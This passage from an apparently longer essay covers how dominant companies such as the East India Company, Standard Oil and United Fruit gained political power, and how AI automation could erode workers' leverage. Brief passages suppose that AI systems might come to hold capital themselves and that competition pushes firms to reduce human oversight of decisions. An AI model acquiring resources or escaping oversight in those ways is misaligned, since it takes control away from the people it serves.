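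The British government gained control of the Company largely because the Company ran out of money. Its shares reached £276 in December 1768 and had fallen to £122 by July 1784. Between those dates, the Company faced a war in southern India and a terrible famine in Bengal, and in 1772 it asked the government for a loan. A law of 1773 gave ministers some oversight in return for the loan, and another in 1784 put a government board above the directors on political questions. The National Army Museum also links the Company's loss of independence to misrule and repeated bail-outs. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and of trade with China in 1833. The Company still governed much of India until 1858, when the Crown took over after a rebellion that the Company's own soldiers had started. By then the Company had long answered to the British state, in which Indians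 had no vote.

### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. It grew through efficient refining, acquisitions and cheap transport, without a charter or an army. Because it shipped so much oil, railways secretly charged it less than smaller refiners. Part of the discount reflected a real saving, since full trains on a regular schedule cost less to run. But a plan of 1871 would also have paid Rockefeller's group a share of the freight charges on its rivals' oil, a payment unrelated to the cost of shipping. The plan soon collapsed, but Standard Oil had already used the threat of it to help buy 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* puts the company's share of American refining capacity in the late nineteenth century at up to 90 per cent.

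Standard Oil also paid politicians. American Heritage's *Hearst's Little Time Bomb* reprints letters that its vice-president, John Archbold, wrote to Senator Joseph Foraker of Ohio in 1900. In February Archbold hoped there would be "no difficulty in killing" a bill. He sent Foraker $15,000 in March and another $15,000 in April. Foraker said the money was for legal work in Ohio that had no connection with Congress. One bill that Archbold wanted stopped did fail, but its author said it had simply not won a majority. The letters prove that the company paid a senator, but not that he changed the law for it.

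William Randolph Hearst, a newspaper owner who had attacked big companies for years, obtained the letters in the winter of 1904–5 and published them during the 1908 election campaign. Foraker lost his seat, according to the National Archives' *Campaign Brick*. Standard Oil had no more success with the president. Archbold later testified that the company had given $100,000 to the Republican campaign of 1904, which Theodore Roosevelt won. In his *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Moses E. Clapp*, Roosevelt denied knowing of any request for the money. His government sued to break up the company in 1906.

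Differences between American states' laws had helped the company survive an earlier legal challenge. After an Ohio court ruled against the trust in 1892, its owners moved control to New Jersey, where the law let one company hold shares in others. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, more than thirty supposedly separate subsidiaries could then act as a single firm under shared directors. Dividing authority among many states protects the public less when a company can choose which state's laws govern it.

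By 1911 Standard Oil's share of refining had fallen below 70 per cent. Drillers had found vast new oil fields in Texas, and Texaco, Gulf and Shell were competing for customers. According to EBSCO, the company's share kept growing after 1901 as it bought independent refineries, but Cato's refining figures show a decline. In May 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the company to split, and 34 separate firms emerged. Some later recombined, and the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)* names ExxonMobil and Chevron as direct descendants. Rivals had weakened the company before the court ruled, although nobody can know how far its share would have fallen without the breakup.

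### The Southern Pacific Railroad

The Southern Pacific had a much firmer hold on California than Standard Oil ever had on Washington. Gendzel's *The People versus the Octopus* traces its power to the transcontinental line that its predecessor, the Central Pacific, helped complete in 1869 with generous public subsidies. The company soon controlled nearly all transport into, out of and within the state. When the price of a crop or product rose, it raised its rates and so kept most of the gain. It also made towns pay for a connection. In 1872 Charles Crocker, one of the owners, threatened to "make the grass grow in the streets" of Los Angeles if the city's council refused.

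California adopted a new constitution in 1879 to regulate and tax the railway, and Gendzel thinks this drew the company into politics. The new rules gave it a reason to control the people who applied them. Its lobbyists and lawyers bribed legislators, judges and newspaper editors, and its agents controlled party conventions. It also sometimes used force. W. W. Norton's *The Progressive Movement and Its Impact on California Politics* describes a land dispute at Mussel Slough in May 1880, in which the railway sent a United States marshal and hired gunmen, and seven men died.

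Competition lowered fares only briefly. The Santa Fe railway reached Los Angeles in the 1880s, and a price war in 1887 cut the fare from Kansas City to one dollar, but fares soon rose again.

In 1910 Hiram Johnson, a prosecutor, won the governorship by promising to "kick the railroad out of politics". Fox & Hounds Daily's *After 100 Years, It's Time To Stop Bashing The Railroad* (2011) argues that the railroad's influence was already fading, and that Johnson owed his success to other businesses. Oil producers, farmers, grocers, banks and manufacturers had to ship goods by rail and resented the rates. They could not switch to another railroad, but they had their own money and votes.

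The legislature of 1911 tightened railway regulation. Later that year voters approved, by three to one, amendments that let them propose laws by petition, repeal laws and remove officials. Johnson's supporters wanted voters to have these powers in case the railway regained its influence. Other interests soon learned to use them. In 1914 saloon and brothel owners organised the removal of a state senator who had voted for laws against their trades. Some of the signatures on their petition were false.

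### United Fruit in Central America

The United Fruit Company was formed in 1899, when a Boston importer merged with the businessman Minor Keith's plantation and railway businesses in Central America. For decades it sold well over half of the bananas eaten in the United States. Bananas spoil quickly, so a grower needs a railway, a port and fast ships to get them to market. In Guatemala, United Fruit had huge plantations, controlled the main Atlantic port and held a large stake in the railway that served it. Governments had granted it land and tax exemptions, partly because they wanted railways they could not afford to build.

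Governments also used force against companies' workers. In December 1928 Colombian soldiers shot striking banana workers at Ciénaga. Their general counted 47 dead, while the American embassy passed on a report of more than a thousand. Smaller companies could benefit from violence too. In 1910 and 1911 Samuel Zemurray, who owned a banana company much smaller than United Fruit, financed an armed expedition that helped return a friendly former president, Manuel Bonilla, to power in Honduras. Bonilla then gave Zemurray land and tax privileges. United Fruit bought Zemurray's company in 1929.

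Historians still disagree about United Fruit's role in the Guatemalan coup of 1954. A land reform under President Jacobo Árbenz let the government take uncultivated land from large estates. In 1953 the government took more than 200,000 acres from United Fruit and offered about $627,000, based on the value the company had declared for tax. The US State Department demanded nearly $16 million on the company's behalf. In June 1954 a few hundred men armed and trained by the CIA crossed the border, and Guatemala's own army officers forced Árbenz to resign.

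In explaining the 1954 coup against Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer's *Bitter Fruit* (1982) emphasised United Fruit's lobbying and connections. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, and his brother Allen, who ran the CIA, had both worked at a law firm that had represented the company. Piero Gleijeses's *Shattered Hope* (1991) gave much more weight to American fear of communism, since some of Árbenz's closest advisers were communists. One of them, José Manuel Fortuny, told Gleijeses, "They would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas."

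Five days after Árbenz resigned, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit under antitrust law. A company in control of American policy would presumably have prevented the suit, so it favours Gleijeses's account. United Fruit may still have influenced what officials and journalists believed about Guatemala, because it had spent years on a publicity campaign against the country's reforms. In 1958 the company agreed to help create a competitor, and in 1972 it sold its Guatemalan plantations to Del Monte.

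### German cartels and the Nazi regime

A more serious claim is that concentrated industry helped bring Hitler to power. In *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), the American legal scholar Tim Wu used the German example to warn about large companies today. A Hoover Institution essay responds that "historical myths" drive the antitrust movement to which Wu belongs.

German industry was concentrated. Courts had enforced agreements between cartel members since 1897, and IG Farben, the product of a merger in 1925, dominated the chemical industry. Henry Ashby Turner examined the records of companies and business associations for *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985) and found that large firms gave most of their political money to the Nazis' conservative rivals. The Nazi party raised most of its money from membership dues, collections and admission charges at its meetings. A few industrialists,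 such as the steel magnate Fritz Thyssen, supported Hitler early, but Turner thought they were exceptions.

Big business gave the Nazis much more money once Hitler was in office. On 20 February 1933, three weeks after he became chancellor, he and Hermann Göring met about two dozen industrialists and asked them to fund the coming election campaign. IG Farben gave 400,000 marks. Thomas Ferguson and Hans-Joachim Voth found in 2008 that one in seven listed firms, including many of the largest, had substantial links with the party by then. Those firms' shares outperformed others by 5 to 8 per cent between January and March. The gains show that investors valued a connection to the new government, but the firms could have profited from it even if they had done little to bring it to power.

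In "Fascism and Monopoly" (2020), Daniel Crane argued that economic concentration made it easier for the Nazi regime to consolidate its power and prepare for war, since a dictator can direct one chemical giant more easily than hundreds of independent firms. He accepted that monopolies were not the main cause of Hitler's rise. The regime seems to have seen the advantage of concentration too, since in July 1933 it gave itself the power to force companies into cartels. Turner's findings are strong evidence against the claim that cartels bought the government, but they do not address Crane's argument about what the government could do with the cartels. Hayek saw the same danger in combining powers that had been separate.

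### Dominant firms that stayed out of power

IBM was as dominant in its industry as most of these companies were in theirs, but it had little say over who governed. In the 1960s it made about 70 per cent of the large computers in use. Its customers had written their programs for its machines and could not easily change supplier. IBM lobbied, and it sold a great deal to public agencies, but it had a policy against political donations. The Justice Department sued it in 1969 and did not drop the case until 1982.

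By then small computers were creating a market that IBM did not control. When IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, it bought the operating system from Microsoft and the processor from Intel, and other firms soon built compatible machines. A Cato Institute table ranks IBM first among American companies by market value in 1980 and 1990, but outside the top ten in 2000. The antitrust case may have made IBM more cautious towards newcomers, so its decline does not prove that markets can limit a dominant firm's power without courts.

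A&P, a grocery chain, was the world's largest retailer in the 1930s, but it lost political battles to much smaller firms. Independent grocers could not match its prices, so they asked politicians for help. Many states put special taxes on chain stores, and in 1936 Congress restricted the discounts that large buyers could get from suppliers. The independents had influence because there was a grocer in almost every town, and legislators knew him and his customers. Olson's theory of small groups would suggest that A&P should have won.

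Picking IBM and A&P also introduces some selection bias. The Cato table is a rough check because it lists the ten most valuable companies of 1980, whatever happened to them later. Only Exxon, by then merged with Mobil, was still in the top ten in 2019. None of the ten came to govern Americans, although several had great influence over energy policy, and some had more power in poor countries with oil. Five of them (Exxon, Mobil, Chevron, Amoco and Atlantic Richfield) were descendants of Standard Oil, so a break-up and new rivals did not stop its parts from becoming very large.

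### A century of rising concentration

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax statistics from 1918 to 2018 to measure the largest corporations' share of the whole American economy, so its findings do not depend on which companies were selected. The top 1 per cent of corporations held 70 per cent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 per cent by 2018. The share of the top 0.1 per cent rose from 47 to 88 per cent. Manufacturing and mining became more concentrated mostly before the 1970s, and shops and services mostly afterwards.

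American democracy survived this century and in some ways became more democratic. Women gained the vote nationally in 1920, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 gave most Black southerners a vote that their states had denied them. This record does not fit the simple claim that more economic concentration leads to private rule.

The record is less reassuring about monopoly than it may seem, because it does not measure market power. If a supermarket chain opens in fifty more towns, national concentration rises, but each town may have one more shop to choose from. Concentration rose over the century, but profit margins did not. The top 0.1 per cent contains thousands of companies, enough for the many independent centres of economic power that Friedman wanted. The data therefore cover a country where large firms replaced small ones but no single firm replaced the rest.

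In a 2022 version of the paper, Kwon and colleagues found that concentration rose most where firms put a larger share of their investment into research and information technology. They attributed the rise to growing economies of scale, and found no significant relationship between concentration and the number of antitrust cases or the budget of the Justice Department's antitrust division. AI requires much research and computing, so it will probably increase concentration further.

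### Which advantages led to political power

| Company | Source of dominance | Political power | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Royal charter, then tax revenue | Governed much of India with its own army | Parliament, from 1773; a rebellion in 1857 |
| Standard Oil | Scale, railway rebates, pipelines | Paid access to some politicians | New oil fields and rivals; the break-up of 1911 |
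| Southern Pacific | Control of rail routes, public subsidies | Strong hold on California's government | Business customers and voters, in 1910 and 1911 |
| United Fruit | Land, railway and port concessions | Great influence over several small states | Strikes, land reform and an American antitrust suit |
| IBM | Scale, customers' existing programs | Little | Small computers and the firms that made them |

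The strength of the government a company faced seems to explain these differences better than the company's size. Two of the companies each dealt with two governments and got much further against the weaker one. The East India Company was rich in both London and Bengal, but in London it had to pay for favours and once lost its monopoly to a higher bidder. United Fruit benefited when soldiers broke a strike in Colombia, but it could not prevent a lawsuit in Washington. Zemurray's expedition shows that even a small firm can help overthrow a weak government, while IBM had little hold over a strong one.

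State privileges mattered almost as much. The East India Company, the Southern Pacific and United Fruit all got their start from them, and had a reason to enter politics because officials could revoke them. The East India Company paid its largest bribes in the year its charter was at stake. IBM had less to gain from controlling legislators because its position depended on its customers' software, which no legislator could cancel.

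Control of a bottleneck ranks next. Farmers in California and growers in Guatemala could not sell their crops without the railway, so whole regions depended on one company. The company also made enemies of everyone who had to pay it. Private force was less common than the stories suggest. Only the East India Company had its own large army. A marshal accompanied the California railway's gunmen, and United Fruit relied on other people's soldiers. Five companies are too few for a firm ranking, but they were most dangerous where they controlled something essential and the local state was too weak or too poor to provide an alternative.

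### Who restrained them

Opponents were most effective when they had resources the monopoly did not control. London's rival merchants could lend the government more than the East India Company offered, California's shippers could pay for Johnson's campaign, and Texaco and Gulf had their own oil. Guatemalan peasants had a strong complaint, but the government that acted on it fell about two years after passing its land reform.

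Workers sometimes succeeded too. Weavers won a ban on Indian cloth, and in 1954 a strike by tens of thousands of Honduran banana workers led United Fruit to recognise a union. The Company's Indian soldiers did the most to end its rule, but they did not win their own freedom.

Newspaper reports mattered when somebody could act on them. Southern Pacific had used money to influence Californian editors for years, but Hearst was already rich and did not need Standard Oil's money. The courts acted late, and their aim was narrower than the public's. Lamoreaux (2019), in *The Problem of Bigness*, argues that Americans have always feared the political dangers of large companies as well as their prices. But the law of the early twentieth century focused on how large firms treated competitors, to avoid punishing those that had grown by innovating. It could break up Standard Oil for excluding rivals,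 but it did not cover paying a senator.

These remedies were slow. Parliament put a board over the East India Company 19 years after the company began taxing Bengal. The Southern Pacific dominated California for about three decades after the constitution of 1879, and the antitrust suit against United Fruit came more than half a century after the company was founded. Slow remedies worked against Standard Oil partly because its advantage was eroding in the meantime. They helped the people of Bengal much less, because the famine came before the reforms.

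### What an AI company would share with them

A leading AI developer already has the size, but it has no charter, and its home government is strong, as the Commerce Department showed when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in 2026. In that respect it resembles Standard Oil or IBM more than the East India Company. That could change if a licensing system kept newcomers out and gave the leading developers a privilege that officials could withdraw. The risk of losing such a privilege gave the older companies their strongest reason to seek control of officials.

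A developer controls a bottleneck only for customers who need the best model, since the rest can use open-weight ones. But nearly every developer depends on Nvidia and TSMC for chips, so the closest match to the Southern Pacific in today's AI industry may be a supplier of chips or computing capacity. Such a supplier's customers include some of the richest companies in the world, which, like California's shippers, can afford to fight back.

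AI developers have no soldiers, but a model that can break into other people's computers would give its owner a kind of force that Standard Oil never had. However, governments are trying to obtain the same ability.

AI developers most resemble United Fruit in smaller countries. A government that runs its tax office and hospitals on one foreign developer's models, and has no local engineers who could replace those models, would be in a weak position to regulate that developer. Guatemala could not build a second railway in the 1930s, but a small country today can at least download an open model and rent computers elsewhere to run it, if open models are good enough for the work.

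## What workers' leverage was worth, and what happens if AI replaces them

Honduran banana workers won a union from United Fruit by refusing to work, and the East India Company lost India after its own soldiers rebelled. Both companies depended on the people who defied them. Exit lets badly treated workers and customers protect themselves by leaving, but when enough people withdraw their work at once, they can also stop an employer or a government from doing what it wants.

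### Strikes, refusals and taxes

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor of Germany. The elected ministers fled. Trade unions called a general strike that stopped the trains and cut off the city's power, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to pay out money on his signature. Kapp's soldiers could hold the government buildings but could not do the strikers' work, and he gave up after four days.

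*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have always depended on their citizens in this way. A state needs people to run the economy and its offices, pay taxes, and serve in the army and police. It also needs most of them to cooperate without being forced, since no country has enough inspectors to visit every taxpayer. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers therefore had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments' investments in education and the rule of law helped both countries become democracies within two generations.

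Refusing orders can stop a ruler only if he runs out of people willing to carry them out. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the government imprisoned him and sent other units.

Scarce labour gives workers leverage only where they can withhold it. Where they can't, being needed can make them less free. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century and made labour scarce. English peasants gained higher wages and gradually escaped serfdom, despite laws meant to hold wages down. In much of eastern Europe, landlords needed workers just as badly, but they later tightened serfdom and used force to keep them.

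Employees have sometimes restrained technology companies too. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and the company let the contract lapse. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. The staff had overruled the board that was supposed to oversee the company, so their leverage did not obviously serve the public. But the board could not run an AI developer without its researchers, and such a threat gets weaker as AI does more of the research.

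### The claim that need mattered more than competition

Friedman thought employees were safe because they could work for somebody else. According to a newer argument, their real protection was that the powerful needed the population as a whole. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that democracy rests on this need, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if ordinary people lose their economic leverage. He also thought the need to find people to carry out their orders had limited autocrats, because most people refuse orders they find too extreme. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that limit.

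Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between people's explicit control, such as voting or boycotts, and the implicit influence they have because society can't function without them. They think the implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it. In their account, this influence can disappear without anyone plotting to seize power. Each company and ministry replaces people because AI does a particular job better or more cheaply, and the public's influence shrinks a little each time.

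Some people call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that is supposed to afflict oil-rich countries. Governments and companies invest in people partly because they get taxes, profits or political support in return. If most of the money comes from AI, much of that return disappears. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, but a government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to pay for the school.

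This is also the second of the three ways in which Carvalho thinks AI could disrupt politics. He says it does not depend on how concentrated the AI industry becomes. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some wealth and power because strikes and riots threatened their safety and their factories. Even a feudal lord needed a blacksmith, a steward and people to grow his food. With capable robots, the owner of a car factory could convert it to make machines that farm, cook and clean for his family. He would need no workers, and he would have no sales or wages for the government to tax.

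Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case. The idea that a family with a robot factory could withdraw from the economy is hard to believe, because the family would still need chips, metals and spare parts from hundreds of other firms. But those firms might not need many workers either, so the owners could depend heavily on one another and very little on anyone else.

The history behind the claim is also open to dispute. Carvalho relies on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites extended the vote to avoid revolution. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many members of the elite in nineteenth-century Britain wanted a wider electorate because it would push politicians to spend on public services instead of favours. Fear of revolution also does little to explain why so many countries gave women the vote. If people won rights for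 several reasons, those rights may not all depend on the economic value of their work.

### Why perfect competition would not bring it back

Suppose a clerk's work is worth $40 an hour to any firm that hires her. If her town has only one employer, she might earn $25, because she has nowhere else to go. If many firms compete for her, she can leave for a better offer, so they will bid her wage up to nearly $40.

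Now suppose AI can do the same work for $2 an hour. No firm will pay her much more than that, however many firms there are, because a firm that did would have higher costs than its rivals and lose customers. She has also lost her leverage. If she goes on strike, her employer can replace her with AI at the same price and lose almost nothing, even if every clerk in the country joins her.

Stronger competition could even speed up her replacement. A secure monopoly can afford to keep her on at $25, out of kindness or to avoid a scandal, but a firm in a perfectly competitive market has no spare profit to pay for this. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to apply to decisions, with companies that insist on close human oversight losing ground to those that hand more over to AI. Competition between AI developers would also lower the most she can earn as a clerk if it cut the price of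 AI labour, say from $2 an hour to 20 cents.

Competition would still pass most of the saving on the clerk's work to customers as lower prices, instead of leaving it with a monopolist. Anyone with another source of income would be better off. But firms that usually want different things from the government would have the same interest here, since none of them would need the clerk.

### How automation divides income between workers and owners

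Workers get power from their income as well as from their ability to withhold work. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets such as machines, buildings and companies, and the rest goes to workers. In rich countries the capital share has stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent, even though the amount of capital has grown enormously.

Whether more capital raises that share depends on how easily capital can replace labour. Economists often describe the relationship with this formula:

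Y = [⅓K^ρ + ⅔L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when capital can replace labour more easily. If each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, then:

income from capital ÷ wages = ½ × (K/L)^(1 − 1/σ)

Suppose K and L both start at 1, so capital gets one third of income. Then capital grows tenfold while labour stays the same. The table sets output, wages and income from capital at 100 before the change.

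| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share | Output | Total wages | Total income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 33% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 143 | 204 | 20 |
| 1 | 33% | 215 | 215 | 215 |
| 2 | 61% | 296 | 172 | 544 |

When the elasticity is 0.5, owners have ten times as much capital but earn only a fifth as much from it. Trammell and Patel explain this with hammers in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers pile up, each is worth less and hands are worth more. When the elasticity is 2, machines can work without hands, so extra machines stay useful.

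Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that capital had long been easy to substitute for labour, and that inequality therefore tends to grow unless something like a war interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 77 studies, containing 2,419 estimates, which found that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has been below 1, at least in the United States. But they think he will probably be right about the future, because advanced AI and robots could do the work that has always made labour scarce, and capital's share of income would then approach 100 per cent.

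Wages rise in every row of the table, even when workers' share of income falls. In this formula, extra capital always makes workers more productive. For wages to collapse, machines have to take over tasks that only people could do before.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled how wages change as machines become able to do more tasks. In one example, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages rise quickly until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, because the remaining tasks need people and there are too few workers to do them. From about 83 per cent, wages fall steeply, losing about 85 per cent of their value. By the time machines can do ten elevenths of tasks (about 91 per cent), a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

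If that is right, workers could have more leverage than ever shortly before they lose it. When machines do everything in a port except one safety check, the few people who do the check can shut down the port by refusing to work, which gives their employer a strong reason to automate the check next. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers' leverage will last.

Even near full automation, workers' incomes need not disappear. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that in its main model, labour income depends on the remaining scope for human work multiplied by the productivity of the surrounding economy. If that scope shrinks to a tenth but productivity raises the value of the remaining work twentyfold, total labour income doubles. It collapses only if the scope shrinks faster than the value of the remaining work grows.

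In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht calls the point where labour earns nothing a "knife-edge", and argues that ordinary economics will apply as long as people still contribute. He adds that fast progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so owners need compensation for capital that loses value quickly. If someone earns $100 a year from chips but has to spend $60 replacing them, his capital share overstates his power, because he has only $40 to spend on himself or on politics.

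### Who would own the capital

A high capital share would matter less if everyone owned a similar amount of capital, but at present they do not. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, about 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares at all.

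Poorer people may own the wrong kind of capital to gain from AI. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, typically their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Many of the fastest-growing AI firms are private and sell shares mainly to large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent when Trammell and Patel wrote.

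Differences in saving and returns would widen the gap. Suppose one family's fortune grows by 8 per cent a year and another's by 5 per cent, because the first family saves more and has access to better investments. After 50 years, the ratio of the first fortune to the second will have roughly quadrupled. In the past, capital accumulation pushed wages up and returns down, which helped workers catch up. People without capital could also build companies and overtake old families. Trammell and Patel expect both to stop under full automation, when AI systems that already have owners do the work of entrepreneurs.

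This would also weaken diversion. Keynes hoped that people who wanted power would go into business instead, but they can do that only if effort and talent can still make a fortune. If nearly all future wealth comes from what people already own, politics may be the only career open to an ambitious person without capital.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) points out that a household can lose wages and still gain overall if it owns enough of the capital that replaced them. A clerk with a large holding in an AI company would not need an employer, and could sell her shares if she disapproved of how the company behaved. That would restore some of her freedom to leave, but she would need many other shareholders to side with her to influence the company. Most people do not have such holdings now, and whether they could get them depends on policy.

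Trammell and Patel's forecast also assumes that property rights survive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, finds this very doubtful in a world where AI is better than people at everything, because AI systems might come to hold the capital themselves, or whoever controls the most force might ignore property law. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* also doubts that today's property laws would last, but adds that if robots can make everything for everyone, people may not mind who owns them. That is a better answer to worries about poverty than to worries about power, since people who depend on someone else's robots for housing, food and medicine have reason to care what the owner wants in return.

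### What oil states suggest

Several countries already get much of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. A government that sells oil can tax its people lightly, so it needs their cooperation less. It can also spend the money on soldiers and favours for its supporters.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, including outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals were also associated with authoritarian rule, but farm exports were not. That fits the theory fairly well, because a government can control a mine more easily than thousands of farms.

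Oil states may be undemocratic for other reasons. Many have a history of monarchy or colonial rule that began before anyone found oil. So in 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to the nineteenth century. They found no sign that countries became more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and in many of their tests such countries became somewhat more democratic.

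Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014, in *The Big Oil Change*, that oil seemed to hinder democracy only from about 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies during the 1970s. Before the takeovers, the companies had kept much of the money. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes less from having a valuable resource than from a government's control of the income. AI revenue now goes to private companies first. A state that took most of it, even to support people who had lost their jobs, would look more like an oil state after 1980.

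Good institutions seem to help if a country has them before it finds oil or diamonds. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades, with honest officials and a free press, when it found oil in 1969. It is still a stable democracy, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Botswana was much poorer when it found diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, but it kept holding competitive elections. In 2024 its ruling party lost for the first time and gave up power peacefully. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) found that most of the countries they studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already very democratic did not.

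Autocrats with similar amounts of oil have treated their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, each of which earned about $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to threats of revolt. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion when he took power in 1970 and had good reason to buy his people's loyalty.

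Most countries with leading AI companies or many AI customers are closer to Norway than to Equatorial Guinea, which is reassuring. But oil states have always needed people to run them. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut the country's output by more than half and helped bring down the Shah. A fully automated oil field would have kept pumping, and automated police would not have changed sides. The oil comparison may therefore understate what would happen if AI replaced workers, officials and soldiers together.

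### Work that people might keep

People may keep paying for some work because a human does it. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, described one of his experiments to Patel in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. Participants offered real money for an art print. When they believed it was the only copy, they valued it much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When they heard there were 500 copies, the value of the human-made print dropped sharply, while the value of the AI print stayed the same. Imas concluded that people were partly paying for a connection with the artist.

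He thinks this could apply to many ordinary jobs. AI might do a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, but patients might still pay extra for a person to explain the results. If machines make everything else very cheap, people could spend most of their money on such services, and workers' share of income could stay high. Imas stressed that economists lack the data to say how many jobs would qualify.

Trammell doubts that the human touch will save most jobs, because he expects machines to keep producing new things to buy. He imagined a Mongolian economist several centuries ago who foresaw plenty of horses, yogurt and tents, and predicted that people would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars, computers and thousands of other goods, and still spend very little on singers. Amodei has the same doubt about jobs. He says his sister, who had medical problems during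 a pregnancy, found Claude's bedside manner better than her doctors'.

Even if Imas is right about incomes, these jobs might not give people much political leverage. The Berlin strike worked because Kapp needed trains and electricity, whereas a strike by musicians would not stop a government from collecting taxes or a company from running its data centres.

Comparative advantage is another reason to expect people to keep working. It means that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can either produce $100 worth of drug research or check 50 insurance claims, and a person can check one claim in an hour. Each claim the computer checks costs $2 in lost research, so it makes sense to pay a person up to $2 an hour to check claims instead. If the research were worth $2,000, the person could earn up to $40 an hour.

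Wages therefore depend heavily on whether computing stays scarce. Patel noted that Nvidia's H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years ago, despite the arrival of much better chips, because better models have made each hour of computing more valuable. That helps people who compete with AI. But companies are building more chips as fast as they can, and in the past the value of a given amount of computing halved about every 18 months. Amodei adds that small costs could cancel the gains from trade if AI is thousands of times more productive than people. In the example, an employer who spends $3 an hour sending claims to a person and checking the answers would not hire anybody for $2.

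### Slow adoption and the evidence so far

Companies often take a long time to replace people with machines that already exist. American telephone companies could automate their switchboards by 1920, but took about 20 years to do it. Some work also has to be very reliable, and the law often requires a licensed person to take responsibility for it. Even if AI gets nearly everything right, a firm may keep a lawyer because a rare mistake could ruin the firm.

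Slow adoption gives people time to retrain and governments time to respond, but it can also make a response less likely. Imas told Patel that a sudden rise of two or three percentage points in unemployment would be a national emergency. Most of the telephone operators found other work, often for lower pay, and no emergency followed. According to an essay in The New Republic, AI removes jobs before workers can develop a shared identity and form unions. If each company replaces a few workers a month, workers may never be able to strike effectively.

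So far, AI has not caused mass unemployment. Imas cited a Yale Budget Lab analysis that found hardly any effect on employment across the economy, although hiring of junior programmers seemed to be slightly below trend. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen also found no widespread displacement in August 2026, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

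These results are limited evidence about workers' leverage. A firm that keeps its experienced staff but hires fewer beginners still depends on people today, but will depend on fewer of them in ten years. Headcount is also a poor measure of whether a strike would hurt a firm, because a warehouse may employ as many people as before and still be able to run for a month without them.

In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) says that AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones, and that all three could happen at once. The history of farming supports some optimism about new jobs. Farming employed 81 per cent of American workers in 1810 and about 1 per cent two centuries later, but most farm workers' descendants found other work because machines that harvested wheat could not also keep accounts or teach children. This reason for optimism would not apply to AI that learns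 new jobs as quickly as people invent them.

### Votes without economic leverage

Retired people do little paid work, but politicians in most democracies compete hard for their votes. This suggests that people can keep political power after their labour is no longer useful. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation, and compare it to physical fitness. People used to get fit by working, and when work became less physical, they could go to the gym instead. A society could likewise find deliberate ways to share power once workers no longer gained it as a by-product of their jobs.

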